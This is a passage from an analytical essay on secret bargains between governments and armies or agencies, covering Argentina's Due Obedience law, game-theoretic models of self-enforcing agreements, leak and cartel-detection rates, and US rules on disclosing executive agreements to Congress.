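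On 13 May, 24 days after the meeting, Alfonsín sent Congress the Due Obedience bill, which became law in early June. It declared that officers below the rank of colonel, and many above it, had acted under orders and could not be punished. They remained liable only for rape, for stealing children or changing their identity, and for taking people's real estate.

Besides the dates and Rico's statement, the content of the law supports the case for a bargain. It met the rebels' most important demand and went further than earlier government bills. Galante (2017), in *‘La Constitución y la prudencia’*, compares the versions. Under the bill of December 1983, judges would have presumed that a subordinate had believed his orders were lawful unless someone proved otherwise. The 1987 law allowed no proof to the contrary and made liability depend mainly on an officer's rank instead of his actions. This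 protected most of those who had kidnapped, tortured and murdered prisoners.

### Alfonsín's reply

Alfonsín repeatedly denied making a deal with the rebels and said that the bill predated the mutiny. As a candidate in August 1983, he had distinguished between officers who gave the orders, those who exceeded them and those who only obeyed. He repeated the distinction in a national broadcast soon after taking office (Alfonsín, 1983, *Discurso anunciando la nulidad de la «Ley de Pacificación»*). He wanted trials for the first two groups and announced new rules of evidence on obedience. Voters and Congress could therefore have known that he did not mean to prosecute everyone.

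Congress frustrated the plan in early 1984, when Elías Sapag, a senator with relatives among the disappeared, added an exception for "atrocious or aberrant acts" that covered nearly all the crimes at issue in the trials. Alfonsín later dined with the judges in the junta trial and asked them to define the limits of obedience in their verdict, but they refused. In April 1986 his defence ministry told military prosecutors to seek acquittals for many subordinates, and one of the judges resigned in protest. The Full Stop law came next. These attempts all came before the mutiny, so Rico did not have to persuade Alfonsín to limit the trials.

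Even the most suspicious feature of the 1987 law, its irrebuttable presumption of obedience, had a precedent. *Una batalla de todos los días* (Csipka, 2024) describes a meeting shortly before Alfonsín took office at which the future defence official Horacio Jaunarena proposed such a presumption for soldiers below certain ranks. Alfonsín's legal advisers wanted judges to examine each case. Both sides took the dispute to Alfonsín, who was strict about punctuality and let the lawyers' plan stand after Jaunarena's superior arrived half an hour late. Jaunarena was still working with Alfonsín on the army in 1987, so the idea need not have come from Rico.

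However, the plans were less consistent than Alfonsín's reply suggests. In late 1984 the same advisers drafted a bill that would have barred anyone from pleading obedience to orders as a defence to torture or most killings. The government shelved it because it would have been politically damaging. The Due Obedience law did almost the opposite, so a general intention to limit trials does not fully explain the form the limits took.

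Rubenstein argues that the mutiny helped Alfonsín pass a law he already wanted. Some months afterwards, Alfonsín told a journalist that before the mutiny he had sometimes thought such a crisis might have a "positive side", if he could control it, because it would show people the danger to democracy. Radical Party deputies who had opposed the Full Stop law mostly accepted Due Obedience, though 13 stayed away from the vote. Alfonsín had mentioned his criteria of responsibility at the end of the speech in which he refused to negotiate, and on Easter Sunday nearly all the parties signed a declaration that called for recognising different levels of responsibility. Both statements were public, and the rebels could have read them as offers.

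Rubenstein finds Alfonsín's denial credible because the government and the rebels already wanted much the same thing. But that would also have made it easy for Alfonsín to promise Rico what he already intended to do. If he did, only the promise was secret, since Congress debated the exemption itself, the Due Obedience law, in public. Its members did not know, however, whether the president was free to withdraw or soften the law.

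### Telling a promise from a surrender

In both countries, the most serious rival explanation is that civilians gave in to an open threat without promising anything. Alfonsín later defended his decision in roughly these terms. Notife's *Alfonsín*, a news report, quotes him as saying he had not liked the Due Obedience law, "but with that law I saved the country". The four usual signs of a hidden bargain therefore help only where they can distinguish a promise from a threat.

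The timing in both cases does little to distinguish an agreement from fear, because a frightened government would also legislate on the morning of Gavazzo's court date or within weeks of a mutiny. Concessions made without any threat are better evidence of an agreement. Uruguay's failure to carry out the arrest orders in 1985, more than a year before Medina's open defiance, comes closer to this, although the ministers may already have feared a clash. In Argentina, a dated draft could help settle the question. If the government wrote the rule on ranks before 15 April 1987, the rule could not have been a concession to Rico.

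When a party receives a benefit it never publicly asked for, that suggests an undisclosed term. Uruguay's officers gave up power without publicly demanding protection from trial, and the published terms gave them none. Medina appealed to this reasoning when he remarked that nobody gives everything for nothing. But the officers may have had to leave because their government was isolated, as National Party senators argued. They may also have thought they needed no promise because they were keeping their weapons. In Argentina, the rebels stated their demands publicly, so a secret term isn't needed to explain what they gained.

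A departure from earlier policy is informative only if one compares the details. In Uruguay, parliament refused officers an amnesty in 1985 and gave them something close to one in 1986. A promise from 1984 explains the 1986 decision but not the 1985 one. An innocent explanation is that politicians underestimated how many complaints would follow and how far the army would go to stop them. In Argentina, the aim of limiting trials was old. Only the rule on ranks and the ban on contrary proof were new to government bills. A suspected bargain has to explain those two additions better than Jaunarena's old proposal does.

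How much a reference in a later document proves depends on who wrote it and why. Uruguay's Article 1 mentions an agreement, but the people who wrote it had not been present when the agreement was made and wanted to blame those who had. Alfonsín's message to Congress on the Due Obedience bill mentioned the Easter crisis, but it would have been strange to leave the mutiny out, and mentioning it does not imply that he promised the mutineers anything.

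The beneficiary's own claim that there was an agreement can add to this evidence, but an officer who has just defied a court has good reason to present a concession he forced as one he was already owed. His claim is more convincing if he stated the terms before the other side met them. Medina did something like this in August 1984, when he distinguished men who had followed orders from men who had been dishonest or acted for themselves. The 1986 law drew a similar line by protecting officers who had acted under orders but not those who had committed crimes for money. The match suggests an agreement but does not prove one, because Alfonsín had publicly made a similar distinction in 1983 and the senators could have copied it. Rico announced an agreement but named no terms, so we cannot use the Due Obedience law to confirm that he had one.

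## Models of why officials and powerful bodies make hidden agreements

An official who exempts an army from oversight could announce the exemption and defend it in public, so explaining a hidden agreement means explaining both why the official granted the exemption and why they kept it secret. Political scientists and economists have written much more about the first question than the second.

### The cost of supervising officers

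Duke University political scientist Peter Feaver wrote in a 1996 article, quoted in Contemporary Thinkers' *Samuel Huntington*, that governments want an army strong enough to do anything civilians ask and obedient enough to do only that. His book *Armed Servants* (2003) treats civilians as an employer and the army as an employee whose work is hard to check. *Agency Theory*, an article on whether this model suits African democracies, explains the model in detail.

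In Feaver's terms, an army "works" when it diligently does what civilians want and "shirks" when it does anything else, so officers who energetically pursue their own policy are shirking. Officers also shirk when they drag their feet or leak to the press to undermine a decision, according to the Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld*, an essay that discusses Feaver's book. Officers care about their honour, and they want as much autonomy as possible and policies that do not waste their lives. They also know more about military matters than the minister does. *Agency Theory* compares the minister to a car owner who has to ask the mechanic which repairs are necessary.

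In Feaver's model, civilians choose how closely to monitor the army, and they monitor less when monitoring is harder or more expensive. Officers then decide whether to obey, based on how likely civilians are to notice shirking and whether they would punish it. Standard models of employment assume that punishment follows automatically, but Feaver drops this assumption because a government may be too weak politically to punish a general. *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment* (Bessner and Lorber, 2012) compares two American cases of open insubordination. President Truman dismissed Douglas MacArthur over his conduct in the Korean War, but President Clinton left Colin Powell in his post after Powell had obstructed the plan to let gay people serve openly.

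A minister who is unsure of being able to punish officers has a reason to exempt them from oversight. Monitoring takes effort, and a minister who discovers shirking but cannot punish it looks weak. The minister may do better not to monitor, especially if the officers offer something in return, such as full effort on an operation the minister cares about. Such an exchange goes beyond Feaver's model, in which civilians can monitor less without promising anything.

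Coletta and Feaver (2006), in *Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age*, expect tacit bargaining to become more common as new technology lets civilians watch operations more closely and officers see their autonomy disappearing. They describe bargaining over how many resources a president commits to a crisis, so their work is only indirect evidence about exemptions from oversight.

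Feaver designed the model for countries where civilians do not expect a coup, and he doubts that it works elsewhere. It therefore suits the CIA's understandings with the Justice Department better than the Latin American cases. *Agency Theory* is more optimistic about applying it in other countries, partly because regional organisations could help African governments secure obedience.

The model also has only one employer, but a minister who makes a side agreement works for parliament and the voters, so a bargain that is good for the minister may itself be shirking. Feaver writes that in a democracy "civilians have the right to be wrong". That right belongs to citizens, who use it through the people they elect, and they cannot correct a mistake that the minister hides from them.

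### Pacts and reserved domains

When a military government is leaving power, getting the officers to leave and stay out matters more than supervising them. In *Transitions from Authoritarian Rule*, O'Donnell and Schmitter (1986) analysed the bargains that can make a lasting exit possible. They define a pact as an agreement among a few actors, "explicit, but not always publicly explicated or justified", that changes the rules for exercising power and protects each party's vital interests. Each party agrees not to use its full capacity to harm the others. Parties negotiate pacts when they depend on one another and none can impose its own solution.

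In one account of a typical military pact, a leader within the regime restores basic rights and tolerates some criticism. In return, moderate opponents agree to avoid violence, not to demand power too quickly and not to seek punishment of officers for "excesses" under the old regime. Exempting officers from the courts is thus a normal part of the terms on which an army gives up power. Uruguay's negotiators probably reached only a tacit understanding on trials, which would not count as a pact under a definition that requires an explicit agreement.

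O'Donnell and Schmitter admit that pacts are made by undemocratic means, since a handful of people negotiate them and try to limit their own accountability to everyone else. They still consider pacts desirable where possible, because they think pacts make a viable democracy more likely. Some transitions happen without a pact, for example when the regime is too discredited to negotiate or strong enough to dictate its terms.

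Valenzuela (1990), in *Democratic Consolidation in Post-Transitional Settings*, puts more emphasis on threats. He distinguishes tutelary power, a vague and general supervision of elected governments by the army or another unelected body, from reserved domains, which cover only specific areas of policy. All democracies keep some decisions away from ministers, and his example is the US Federal Reserve. In his narrower sense, a reserved domain is a policy area that elected officials would like to control but leave alone because of open or veiled threats of a return to authoritarian rule. It may rest on a tacit or explicit understanding with unclear limits. He thinks reserved domains could not last without the possibility of a coup.

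O'Donnell and Schmitter describe an exchange, while Valenzuela describes something closer to extortion. The terms of an agreement may look the same in both cases, but its later history can help distinguish them. Governments will probably revoke an exemption based on threats once the army weakens, as Turkey's did with the EMASYA protocol. An exemption that also suits civilians can remain after the threat has passed, as Chile's copper law did.

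Valenzuela's main warning is that successful threats encourage more threats. Officers who have won one concession by hinting at a coup will try again, and civilian groups with similar aims learn to use the fear of a coup too. To become fully democratic, the country may then have to undo a guarantee that helped bring in an elected government.

In *The Legacy of Transitions*, Encarnación (2003) collects stronger criticism of pacts. Terry Karl thought that they produce a "frozen democracy", and Adam Przeworski warned that their makers can become a cartel that shuts out competitors. Encarnación thinks this is too pessimistic and offers Spain as a counterexample. Before the 1977 elections, members of the Franco regime and its opponents settled much of the new system at secret dinners, later called "restaurant agreements". The left accepted the monarchy and gave up its plans for revolution and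 a republic. In return, the regime's reformers legalised parties and trade unions. Spain still became a stable democracy, which Encarnación attributes to the wide range of groups that took part and to parties with deep roots in society.

The Spanish case supports secret negotiations more than secret terms. The negotiators met at private dinners, but everyone could see the resulting monarchy, legal parties and 1978 constitution, so voters who disliked the results knew what to object to.

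### A promise the army cannot trust

An army that gives up power in return for a promise has to consider whether the government will keep that promise once the danger of a coup has passed. In *A Theory of Military Dictatorships*, Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni (2010) show how this problem can make an agreement fail even when both sides would benefit. In their model, a new democracy inherits a large army that the old regime used for repression. The army can attempt a coup at once. If it does not, the government disbands it in the next period, and the soldiers become ordinary workers.

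Since soldiers know this, they ignore promises of future pay and look only at what the government offers now. Let w be the soldier's wage in this period, s the chance that a coup would succeed, m a soldier's income per period under military rule, a the income of an ordinary worker, and r the weight the soldier puts on the next period compared with this one. Soldiers refrain from a coup only if

w ≥ s(m − a) × r/(1 − r).

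Suppose that m is 3, a is 1, r is 0.9 and a coup has an even chance of success. To prevent a coup attempt, the government would have to pay each soldier 9 immediately, but it can never raise more than m, which is 3, so the soldiers attempt a coup. The government could afford to prevent this by paying soldiers 1.8 in every future period, but it cannot make them believe that it will keep paying.

In the paper's model, a foreign threat can make a new democracy safer. A government that needs its army for defence has its own reason to keep paying it, so soldiers can trust its promises more. Governments without foreign enemies have to offer more at the start, because officers expect to become dispensable.

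*Persistence of Civil Wars* (Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni, 2009) presents a companion model in which a government fighting rebels chooses among three army sizes.

| Army | Effect on the civil war | What happens after the war |
|---|---|---|
| Small | May leave it unresolved for years | The army is too weak for a coup |
| Intermediate | Ends it at once | The government cuts the army if it gets the chance; otherwise the army seizes power |
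| Over-sized | Ends it at once | The government can never cut the army and pays it enough to prevent a coup |

An over-sized army costs more than the war requires, but it is strong enough to resist any attempt to reduce it, so it does not need to trust the government and has no reason to strike first. A government with an intermediate army cannot afford to buy the soldiers off if it is likely to get a chance to make cuts. Governments may prefer a small army and an endless war if the rebels are far away and do little damage to the rulers' income. Acemoglu and colleagues give Mobutu's Zaire as an example of the small army, Egypt under Mubarak as an example of the over-sized army, and the Philippines under Marcos as an example of a country that built a strong army against rebels and then faced a coup. They do not test the model on data.

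Neither model includes exemptions from oversight, but an exemption could work like the extra soldiers. An army that has its own revenue and chooses its own commanders is difficult to cut back, because it controls the money and appointments a minister would need to do so. The exemption both rewards the army and protects it if the government later changes its mind. That would explain why officers might prefer a share of copper sales or control over promotions to a pay rise, which the next budget could reverse.

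This explanation accounts less well for secrecy. A guarantee is more reliable in a constitution or a published law, because breaking it would be visible and require a vote. Officers who worry about broken promises should therefore want publicity, and Hindenburg did ask Ebert for a government decree in December 1918. If an agreement stays hidden anyway, the official probably insisted on secrecy, or publication would have destroyed the deal.

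### Huntington's case for autonomy

Samuel Huntington argued in *The Soldier and the State* (1957) that civilians can keep control of the army even when officers gain autonomy. Under what he called objective control, civilians recognise the army as a profession and leave it to manage its own field. *What Military Officers Need to Know About Civil-Military Relations* (2013), published by the US foreign policy think tank FPRI, describes this as the dominant model in the United States. In Huntington's view, professional officers will serve any civilian group that has legitimate authority, and politicians in turn stay out of the army's internal affairs. He thought this arrangement would allow the army to be militarily strong without being politically powerful.

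According to FPRI, Eliot Cohen calls Huntington's theory the "normal" theory but notes that governments have often departed from it. Feaver objects, according to the Ashbrook Center, that American civilians did not adopt objective control during the Cold War by many of the indicators Huntington considered critical. The United States still prevailed. This suggests that an army can be effective without the autonomy Huntington recommended, though it does not show that autonomy is harmful.

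Huntington's argument covers only some of the exemptions in side agreements. *Agency Theory* quotes his 1995 summary, in which officers accept the limits of their competence and civilian leaders make the basic decisions on foreign and military policy. A minister could use this argument to let officers decide how to train troops or conduct a battle. It does not justify a promise that courts will not try officers for torture, because judging crimes is not a military skill. The argument also does not require secrecy, because if professional autonomy makes an army more loyal, a minister can say so in parliament and ask for a law.

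### Why the parties hide the agreement

Hiding an agreement has drawbacks for both sides: the official has to keep other people quiet, and the powerful body, such as an army, receives a promise that few people witnessed. Four motives can outweigh these drawbacks, and they differ in whom the parties need to hide the agreement from.

Someone outside the deal often has the power to stop it. A parliament can refuse the money, a court can order an arrest, and a coalition partner can bring down the government. Officials who fear a veto will hide the agreement from whoever could block it, but they can be less careful with everyone else. This may be why Ebert did not tell the Central Council what he had promised Groener.

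Both sides in a negotiation may want secrecy to protect themselves from their own supporters, who can be as dangerous as opponents with a veto if they feel betrayed. O'Donnell and Schmitter note that a military leader needs partners who can speak for their followers and restrain them. Party leaders who admit that they promised officers immunity may lose this influence, and then the army has little reason to deal with them. The military leader, similarly, has to keep hard-line colleagues out of the talks.

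One motive for secrecy is to keep information from foreign rivals, who could have used knowledge of the agreements behind Chile's arms purchases and Germany's rearmament. Because this is the most respectable motive, officials are likely to cite it even when they have others. One way to check for other motives is to see whether they told anyone who could have kept the secret. A government worried only about foreign rivals could have informed a small parliamentary committee in private. If it told no one in parliament, it probably also wanted to avoid parliament's objections.

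Finally, officials may want to be able to deny the agreement, which is easiest if nothing is in writing. But they could then also deny it to their partner, so the beneficiary tends to want a record. For example, the CIA's lawyer wrote down the 1954 understanding, while Severing wanted nothing on paper.

The motive for secrecy affects how much damage exposure does. An agreement hidden from someone with a veto may collapse as soon as that person hears of it. An agreement hidden only from foreigners could survive a leak to parliament. If an official kept the agreement secret to preserve deniability, exposure may drive that official from office while the army keeps its exemption.

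### How an agreement holds without courts

No court will enforce a secret promise to ignore the law, and a party that sued would have to reveal it. The agreement has to be self-enforcing, which means that it lasts only while each side gains more by keeping it than by breaking it. A simple model of repeated dealings shows what this requires. For each party, let

- c be the payoff per period from keeping the agreement;
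- d be the whole payoff in the period when the party breaks it, so that the one-time gain from cheating is d − c;
- p be the payoff per period after the agreement has collapsed;
- r be the weight the party puts on the next period, between 0 and 1;
- q be the chance in each period that outsiders discover the agreement, which also reduces the payoff to p from then on.

Assume that d is larger than c and c is larger than p. A party that breaks the agreement gets d now and p in every later period, which is worth d + rp/(1 − r) in total. A party that keeps it gets c now. In the next period the agreement is still secret with probability 1 − q, and the party is back where it started. With probability q the secret is out and the party gets p for good. The value of keeping the agreement, V, is therefore

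V = c + r(1 − q)V + rq × p/(1 − r).

Keeping the agreement is the better choice, or at least as good, if V is no smaller than the value of breaking it. After some algebra this becomes

r(1 − q) ≥ (d − c)/(d − p).

The left side measures how much the party values the future, reduced by the risk that exposure will end the agreement anyway. The right side is the gain from cheating, divided by the difference between the payoff from cheating and the payoff after the agreement collapses.

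If d = 10, c = 6, p = 2 and r = 0.6, the right side is 4/8, or 0.5. When the chance of exposure is 0.1 per period, the left side is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, and the agreement holds. When the chance is 0.2, the left side falls to 0.48, and the party does better by cheating. Breaking the agreement is worth 13 in total, while keeping it is worth about 13.7 when the chance of exposure is 0.1 and 12.7 when it is 0.2. The agreement holds as long as the chance of exposure per period is no more than one in six.

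An overseer can therefore end an agreement without discovering it. More auditors or better protection for informants would raise q, and the parties might stop cooperating because they no longer expected the secret to last. But they could instead involve fewer people and write less down, which would lower q again.

Small changes in the other numbers also matter. The table keeps r at 0.6 and changes one payoff at a time.

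| Situation | Threshold | Highest chance of exposure the agreement survives |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| The official needs the army less (c = 5) | 0.63 | None; it fails even with no risk |
| The parties expect to make a new deal after a breach (p = 4) | 0.67 | None; it fails even with no risk |
| Collapse is more painful (p = 0) | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Acemoglu and colleagues describe the commitment problem that arises when the official needs the army less. The agreement becomes less valuable to the official once the emergency is over, and officers who foresee this may break it first. The condition must hold for each party's own values, so one impatient partner is enough to make the agreement fail. An official who faces an election soon may have a low r. If both sides know exactly when the official will leave, neither has a reason to cooperate in the last period, and therefore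 neither has a reason to cooperate in the period before it.

O'Donnell and Schmitter note that pacts often commit the parties to settle later disputes by making further pacts. This helps after an honest misunderstanding, but it is also a difficulty for their account, because a party that cheats can expect another round of talks and so has less reason to comply.

### Mutual blackmail

Keeping an agreement secret lets each side threaten to expose the other, which a public agreement would not. If a minister secretly protects officers from oversight, the officers can reveal that protection, and the minister can reveal what they did. In O'Donnell and Schmitter's account, the parties already hold back from harming each other, and a shared secret increases the harm they could do.

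In the example, suppose that a betrayed partner would disclose everything, and that any disclosure leaves both sides with 0 per period instead of 2. The threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and the agreement now survives an exposure risk of 0.2, at which it failed before. An official in this position cannot withdraw the exemption as freely as in ordinary forbearance.

The result depends on whether the betrayed partner would talk. If one party could leave quietly and still get 2 per period, a heavier penalty for accidental exposure would weaken the agreement, because a person worried about a growing scandal may want to get out before it becomes public. With an exposure risk of 0.1, the value of keeping the agreement would fall from 13.7 to about 13.04, hardly more than the 13 from breaking it.

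A threat to disclose is also hard to believe if disclosure would ruin the person making it. After a betrayal, a general who stays silent gets a payoff of 2 per period and one who talks gets 0, so a calculating general would stay silent. The threat is more credible from someone with little left to lose, such as an officer about to face trial. Uruguay's José Gavazzo reportedly made such a threat in that position.

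### What the numbers leave out

All the payoffs in this example are invented. Nobody can observe how much Ebert valued Groener's support or how much a minister wants to avoid a scandal, and one can usually find numbers afterwards that fit whatever happened. Even q, which is measurable in principle, is known only roughly from the secrets that have come out. The model is more useful for showing which direction a change shifts the parties' incentives than for predicting when a real agreement will end.

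The assumption that exposure ends the agreement is sometimes wrong. Turkey's protocol and Chile's copper payments continued for years after they became public. If the beneficiary is strong enough to keep its exemption after exposure, the risk of exposure gives the parties little reason to end the agreement. That risk is also unlikely to stay constant over time. It may rise as more people learn the secret or when participants retire and write memoirs, and fall as files disappear and witnesses die.

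The model also assumes that an army has a single set of payoffs. The general who negotiates immunity may want a good relationship with the next government, while a captain who tortured prisoners cares mainly about staying out of prison. A minister who keeps a promise to the general can therefore still face a mutiny by the captains. A general who would accept some trials may also be unable to hand his officers over to the courts.

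## How often hidden agreements come out, and what disclosure rules change

How long a hidden agreement lasts depends partly on how likely outsiders are to discover it each year. Researchers have tried to estimate this kind of risk from government scandals and price-fixing cartels. The estimate from scandals is about 0.004 per cent a year for a secret shared by ten people, while estimates from cartels reach 17 per cent a year. Much of the gap comes from how the researchers counted people and which secrets they could study.

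### A leak rate from three scandals

The low figure comes from Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, which set out to test popular ideas such as a faked moon landing. Grimes's model assumes that each insider has the same small chance p of giving the secret away in any year, deliberately or by accident, and that one leak is enough to expose it. If the number of insiders N stays constant, the chance that the secret has come out after t years is

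L = 1 − exp(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N]).

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one insider leaks in a given year.

To estimate p, Grimes took three exposed secrets and assumed that each had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. Setting L to 0.5 and solving for p gives a minimum value for each secret.

| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Minimum p, per million |
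|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| The Tuskegee study, which left Black men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| Unsound forensic work at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 |

Grimes used the lowest of three case estimates, about 4 in a million per insider per year, to give conspirators the benefit of the doubt. At that rate, the chance of exposure over seven years is about 0.03 per cent with ten insiders and 2.8 per cent with 1,000. The estimate from the FBI case would raise these figures to 1.7 and 78 per cent, so the result depends heavily on which case is used.

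The original paper also contained a mathematical error. It applied the formula to groups that shrink as members die, by inserting the number still alive at time t. In one example the chance that the secret had come out rose to 38 per cent after 29 years and then fell, which is impossible, because a secret that is out stays out. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, published five weeks later, replaced the formula with one that adds up the risk over time:

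L(t) = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ [1 − (1 − p)^N(s)] ds).

The correction did not change the main results, which had assumed a constant number of insiders. One contributor to PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) complained of the "apparent insouciance" of the author and editor's response. In *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, Robbins (2017) criticized the mathematics and reported hearing the paper cited on the radio as evidence for the resurrection of Christ. Grimes used the corrected formula again in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*.

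Even the corrected formula treats the bracket as a rate, although it is a probability and cannot exceed 1. The formula therefore gives any secret at least a 37 per cent chance of surviving its first year, even if a billion people know it. This hardly affects the results for small groups.

The head counts matter much more. The figure of 30,000 for PRISM is the NSA's entire staff, as Grimes acknowledges. If only 300 people knew about the programme, p would be a hundred times higher, and ten insiders would face a 2.8 per cent risk of exposure over seven years instead of 0.03 per cent. Overcounting is cautious when the aim is to show that huge conspiracies fail, but it makes a small secret bargain look far safer than the evidence warrants.

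Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, also objects that the sample suffers from selection bias, since all three secrets came out, and that the three have little in common. The Tuskegee researchers even published their results in medical journals. The philosopher M Dentith argues that none of the people who exposed these secrets had taken part in them. Hagen replies that they did at least work for the institutions concerned. Small agreements have few such bystanders. Nobody at the Justice Department could have stumbled on the CIA's 1954 understanding, because the CIA kept the files.

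A leak does not always expose a secret. Hagen's examples are disputed confessions to political murders. In a clearer case, a Communist deputy described Captain Lohmann's submarines and the German press ignored him.

The model is a poor fit for a bargain between two or three leaders because the leaders are not interchangeable. The risk of exposure depends on each leader's motives, and it changes when one of them dies, loses office or has to testify. The model also leaves out discovery by outsiders, such as the film reporter who found Lohmann's fund and the parliamentary commission that found Turkey's protocol on the use of troops.

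At Grimes's rate, a secret kept by ten people has less than a one in 1,000 chance of coming out within 21 years, the time it took for the 1954 understanding to become public. If that rate is right, more than a thousand agreements of that size and age stayed hidden for each one exposed. Nobody can rule this out, but a simpler explanation is that the rate is too low for such groups.

Many agreements do not need to stay secret for years. Hagen cites the philosopher David Coady's point that temporary secrecy is often enough for a conspiracy to succeed. On 20 December 1918, only 40 days after their telephone call, Ebert needed the Central Council not to know about his promises to Groener.

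### Detection rates for cartels

Firms that secretly fix prices, like the parties to a side agreement, cannot enforce their bargain in court and need to hide it from the authorities. Bryant and Eckard (1991), in *Price Fixing*, studied federal cases from 1961 to 1988 and estimated that the chance of the US authorities indicting a cartel in a given year was at most 13 to 17 per cent.

The estimate that a cartel has a 13 to 17 per cent risk of detection each year is based on how long detected cartels lasted, because undetected ones could not be observed. The model treats the beginnings and ends of cartels as random events. If the risk is the same every year, the average time until detection is one divided by that risk, so 13 per cent implies nearly eight years and 17 per cent about six. This is close to the old rule of thumb in Competition Policy International's *Cartel Detection and Duration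 Worldwide* that cartels last five to eight years on average.

If 13 per cent of the cartels still hidden are caught each year, about 38 per cent remain hidden after seven years (0.87⁷). At 17 per cent a year, 27 per cent do. Bryant and Eckard's estimate is an upper limit because their data cover only cartels that the authorities eventually caught. Including cartels that broke up quietly or were never found would lower the rate. Later researchers studied the same question for the European Union, in *Cartels*, and for Spain. *Probability of cartel detection in Spain*, published by the CNMC, the Spanish competition authority, notes that few papers have attempted such an estimate.

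Agreements inside governments are probably detected less often than cartels. A cartel overcharges customers, who can notice and complain, and an agency with investigative powers has the job of finding it. Side agreements seldom have an obvious victim with access to evidence. The body that ought to investigate may also be a party to the agreement, as the Justice Department was in 1954, and officials can classify the records.

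Governments are also more exposed than cartels because they keep archives and lose elections to opponents who can open their files. Exposures come in clusters, which a constant annual rate cannot capture. The CIA's understanding with the Justice Department, for example, lasted two decades and then came out during the inquiries of 1975.

### How common secret alliances were

Leaks do not show how many hidden agreements exist. Data on military alliances come closer to showing this, because historians can count both secret and public treaties once states open their diplomatic archives. These alliances are diplomatic treaties rather than side agreements, but they show how common hidden terms can become.

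Kuo (2020), in *Secrecy among Friends*, found that more than 80 per cent of alliance ties between 1870 and 1916 were partly or completely covert, while hidden pacts were rare in other periods. Kuo attributes this to allies comparing how they are treated. A state that commits openly to one partner and secretly to another suggests that the second matters less, so a government with some hidden alliances has a reason to hide the rest.

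*The logic of secret alliances* (2025) explains the decline differently. In its model, states make secret alliances when others are unsure whose interests are aligned. After the Second World War, most states' loyalties were clearer because the world had divided into two blocs. Nuclear weapons also made alliances better at deterring attack, which reduced the need to hide them. The model also implies that secret alliances make public ones less effective as deterrents.

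Some of the decline in secret alliances may reflect which archives have been opened. The Bolsheviks published the tsar's secret treaties in 1917, and defeat opened other governments' files, while many Cold War records are still closed. Even so, states went from hiding most of their alliances to hiding very few, so a single base rate for secret agreements would mean little. The share kept secret depends on what each side would lose from publicity. An army seeking immunity for its officers may still have much to lose, even when states announce their alliances.

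### Leniency for the first to confess

Competition authorities try to break cartels by sparing the first member to confess from punishment. Since 1993, the US Justice Department has automatically granted this leniency to a qualifying firm that comes forward before an investigation begins. Each member must therefore worry that another will confess first. In the model of self-enforcing agreements, leniency raises both the chance of exposure and the payoff from betrayal.

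Nathan Miller's *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009) compared the number of cartels the US Department of Justice discovered before and after it introduced a new leniency policy in 1993. Discoveries rose at first, then fell below their earlier level. Miller takes this as a sign that the policy first exposed existing cartels and then discouraged new ones. Cartels getting better at hiding could also explain the fall, but not the initial rise.

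In *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, however, Levenstein and Suslow analysed more than 500 cartels that the department prosecuted between 1961 and 2013 and found that the stronger leniency policy had no significant effect on when they broke up. The two results are compatible if leniency mainly stops firms from forming cartels. They did find that cartels were more likely to break up when real interest rates were high, presumably because firms then cared less about future profits. This is rare evidence for the model's prediction that impatient parties abandon hidden agreements.

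Leniency would be hard to apply to ministers and generals. It works only if someone outside the agreement can punish the parties and credibly promise to spare one of them. A parliament could offer immunity to the first participant who testified, and an officer facing trial might accept. But if the arrangement was lawful, as Britain's tribunal held MI5's policy on informants to be, the participants have no legal penalty to escape. Immunity also can't protect a minister from political embarrassment, which is the main punishment ministers face.

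### The duty to report agreements to Congress

In 1969 a US Senate subcommittee began to uncover military assistance and base agreements that presidents had made with foreign governments without telling Congress. In response, the Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 required the State Department to send Congress the text of almost every binding international agreement other than a treaty within 60 days after it took effect. In 1978 Congress extended the requirement to spoken agreements, which officials had to write down. This was partly meant to cover understandings between intelligence services, many of which were spoken.

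The law covers only agreements with foreign parties, so it would not have applied to a bargain between the CIA and the Justice Department. But it is a good test of how well a disclosure duty works, because it has been in force for more than 50 years and outsiders have measured compliance.

For *The Failed Transparency Regime for Executive Agreements* (2020), Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained 5,689 memos that the State Department had sent to Congress with unclassified agreements between 1989 and 2017. They compared the memos with three collections of published agreements. The department's main public database contained only 31 per cent of the agreements, while HeinOnline, a commercial service, had the text of 83 per cent. State Department lawyers said they considered HeinOnline's collection, much of it compiled by the law librarian Igor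 Kavass, more reliable than their own. For 605 of the memos, no collection had the agreement's text, and the researchers believed that nearly 300 of those memos were the first public sign that the agreement existed.

Congress did not always receive the agreements either. In 2004 a House committee learned that the department had failed to send it more than 600 agreements dating back to 1997. Reporting has also often been late.

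| Period | Agreements reported | Share reported late |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 520 | 25% |
| 1981 | 368 | 27% |
| 1993–1999 | – | 13.5% |
| October 2023 – March 2025 | 311 | 29% |

(The last row counts nonbinding agreements too, and uses stricter deadlines.)

Disorganisation explains much of this. Other agencies sent their agreements to the State Department late or did not realise that the law covered them. But widespread carelessness makes deliberate concealment harder to spot, because a missing agreement looks like another clerical failure. The late rates also cover only agreements that the department eventually reported, so they leave out any that an agency never sent in.

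Congress received the agreements, but former committee staff told Hathaway and colleagues that they had no time to review the reports carefully and relied on outside groups to point out problems. Those groups could not see the memos explaining each agreement's legal basis. In a shorter article with the same title, Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2020) say that almost a fifth of the memos cited legal authorities that gave no plausible support for the agreement. Trade deals were even less well documented. Claussen (2022), in *Trade Transparency*, found no clear duty to report them and writes that sometimes even the officials responsible do not know what the deals contain.

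### The 2022 reform and its exemption

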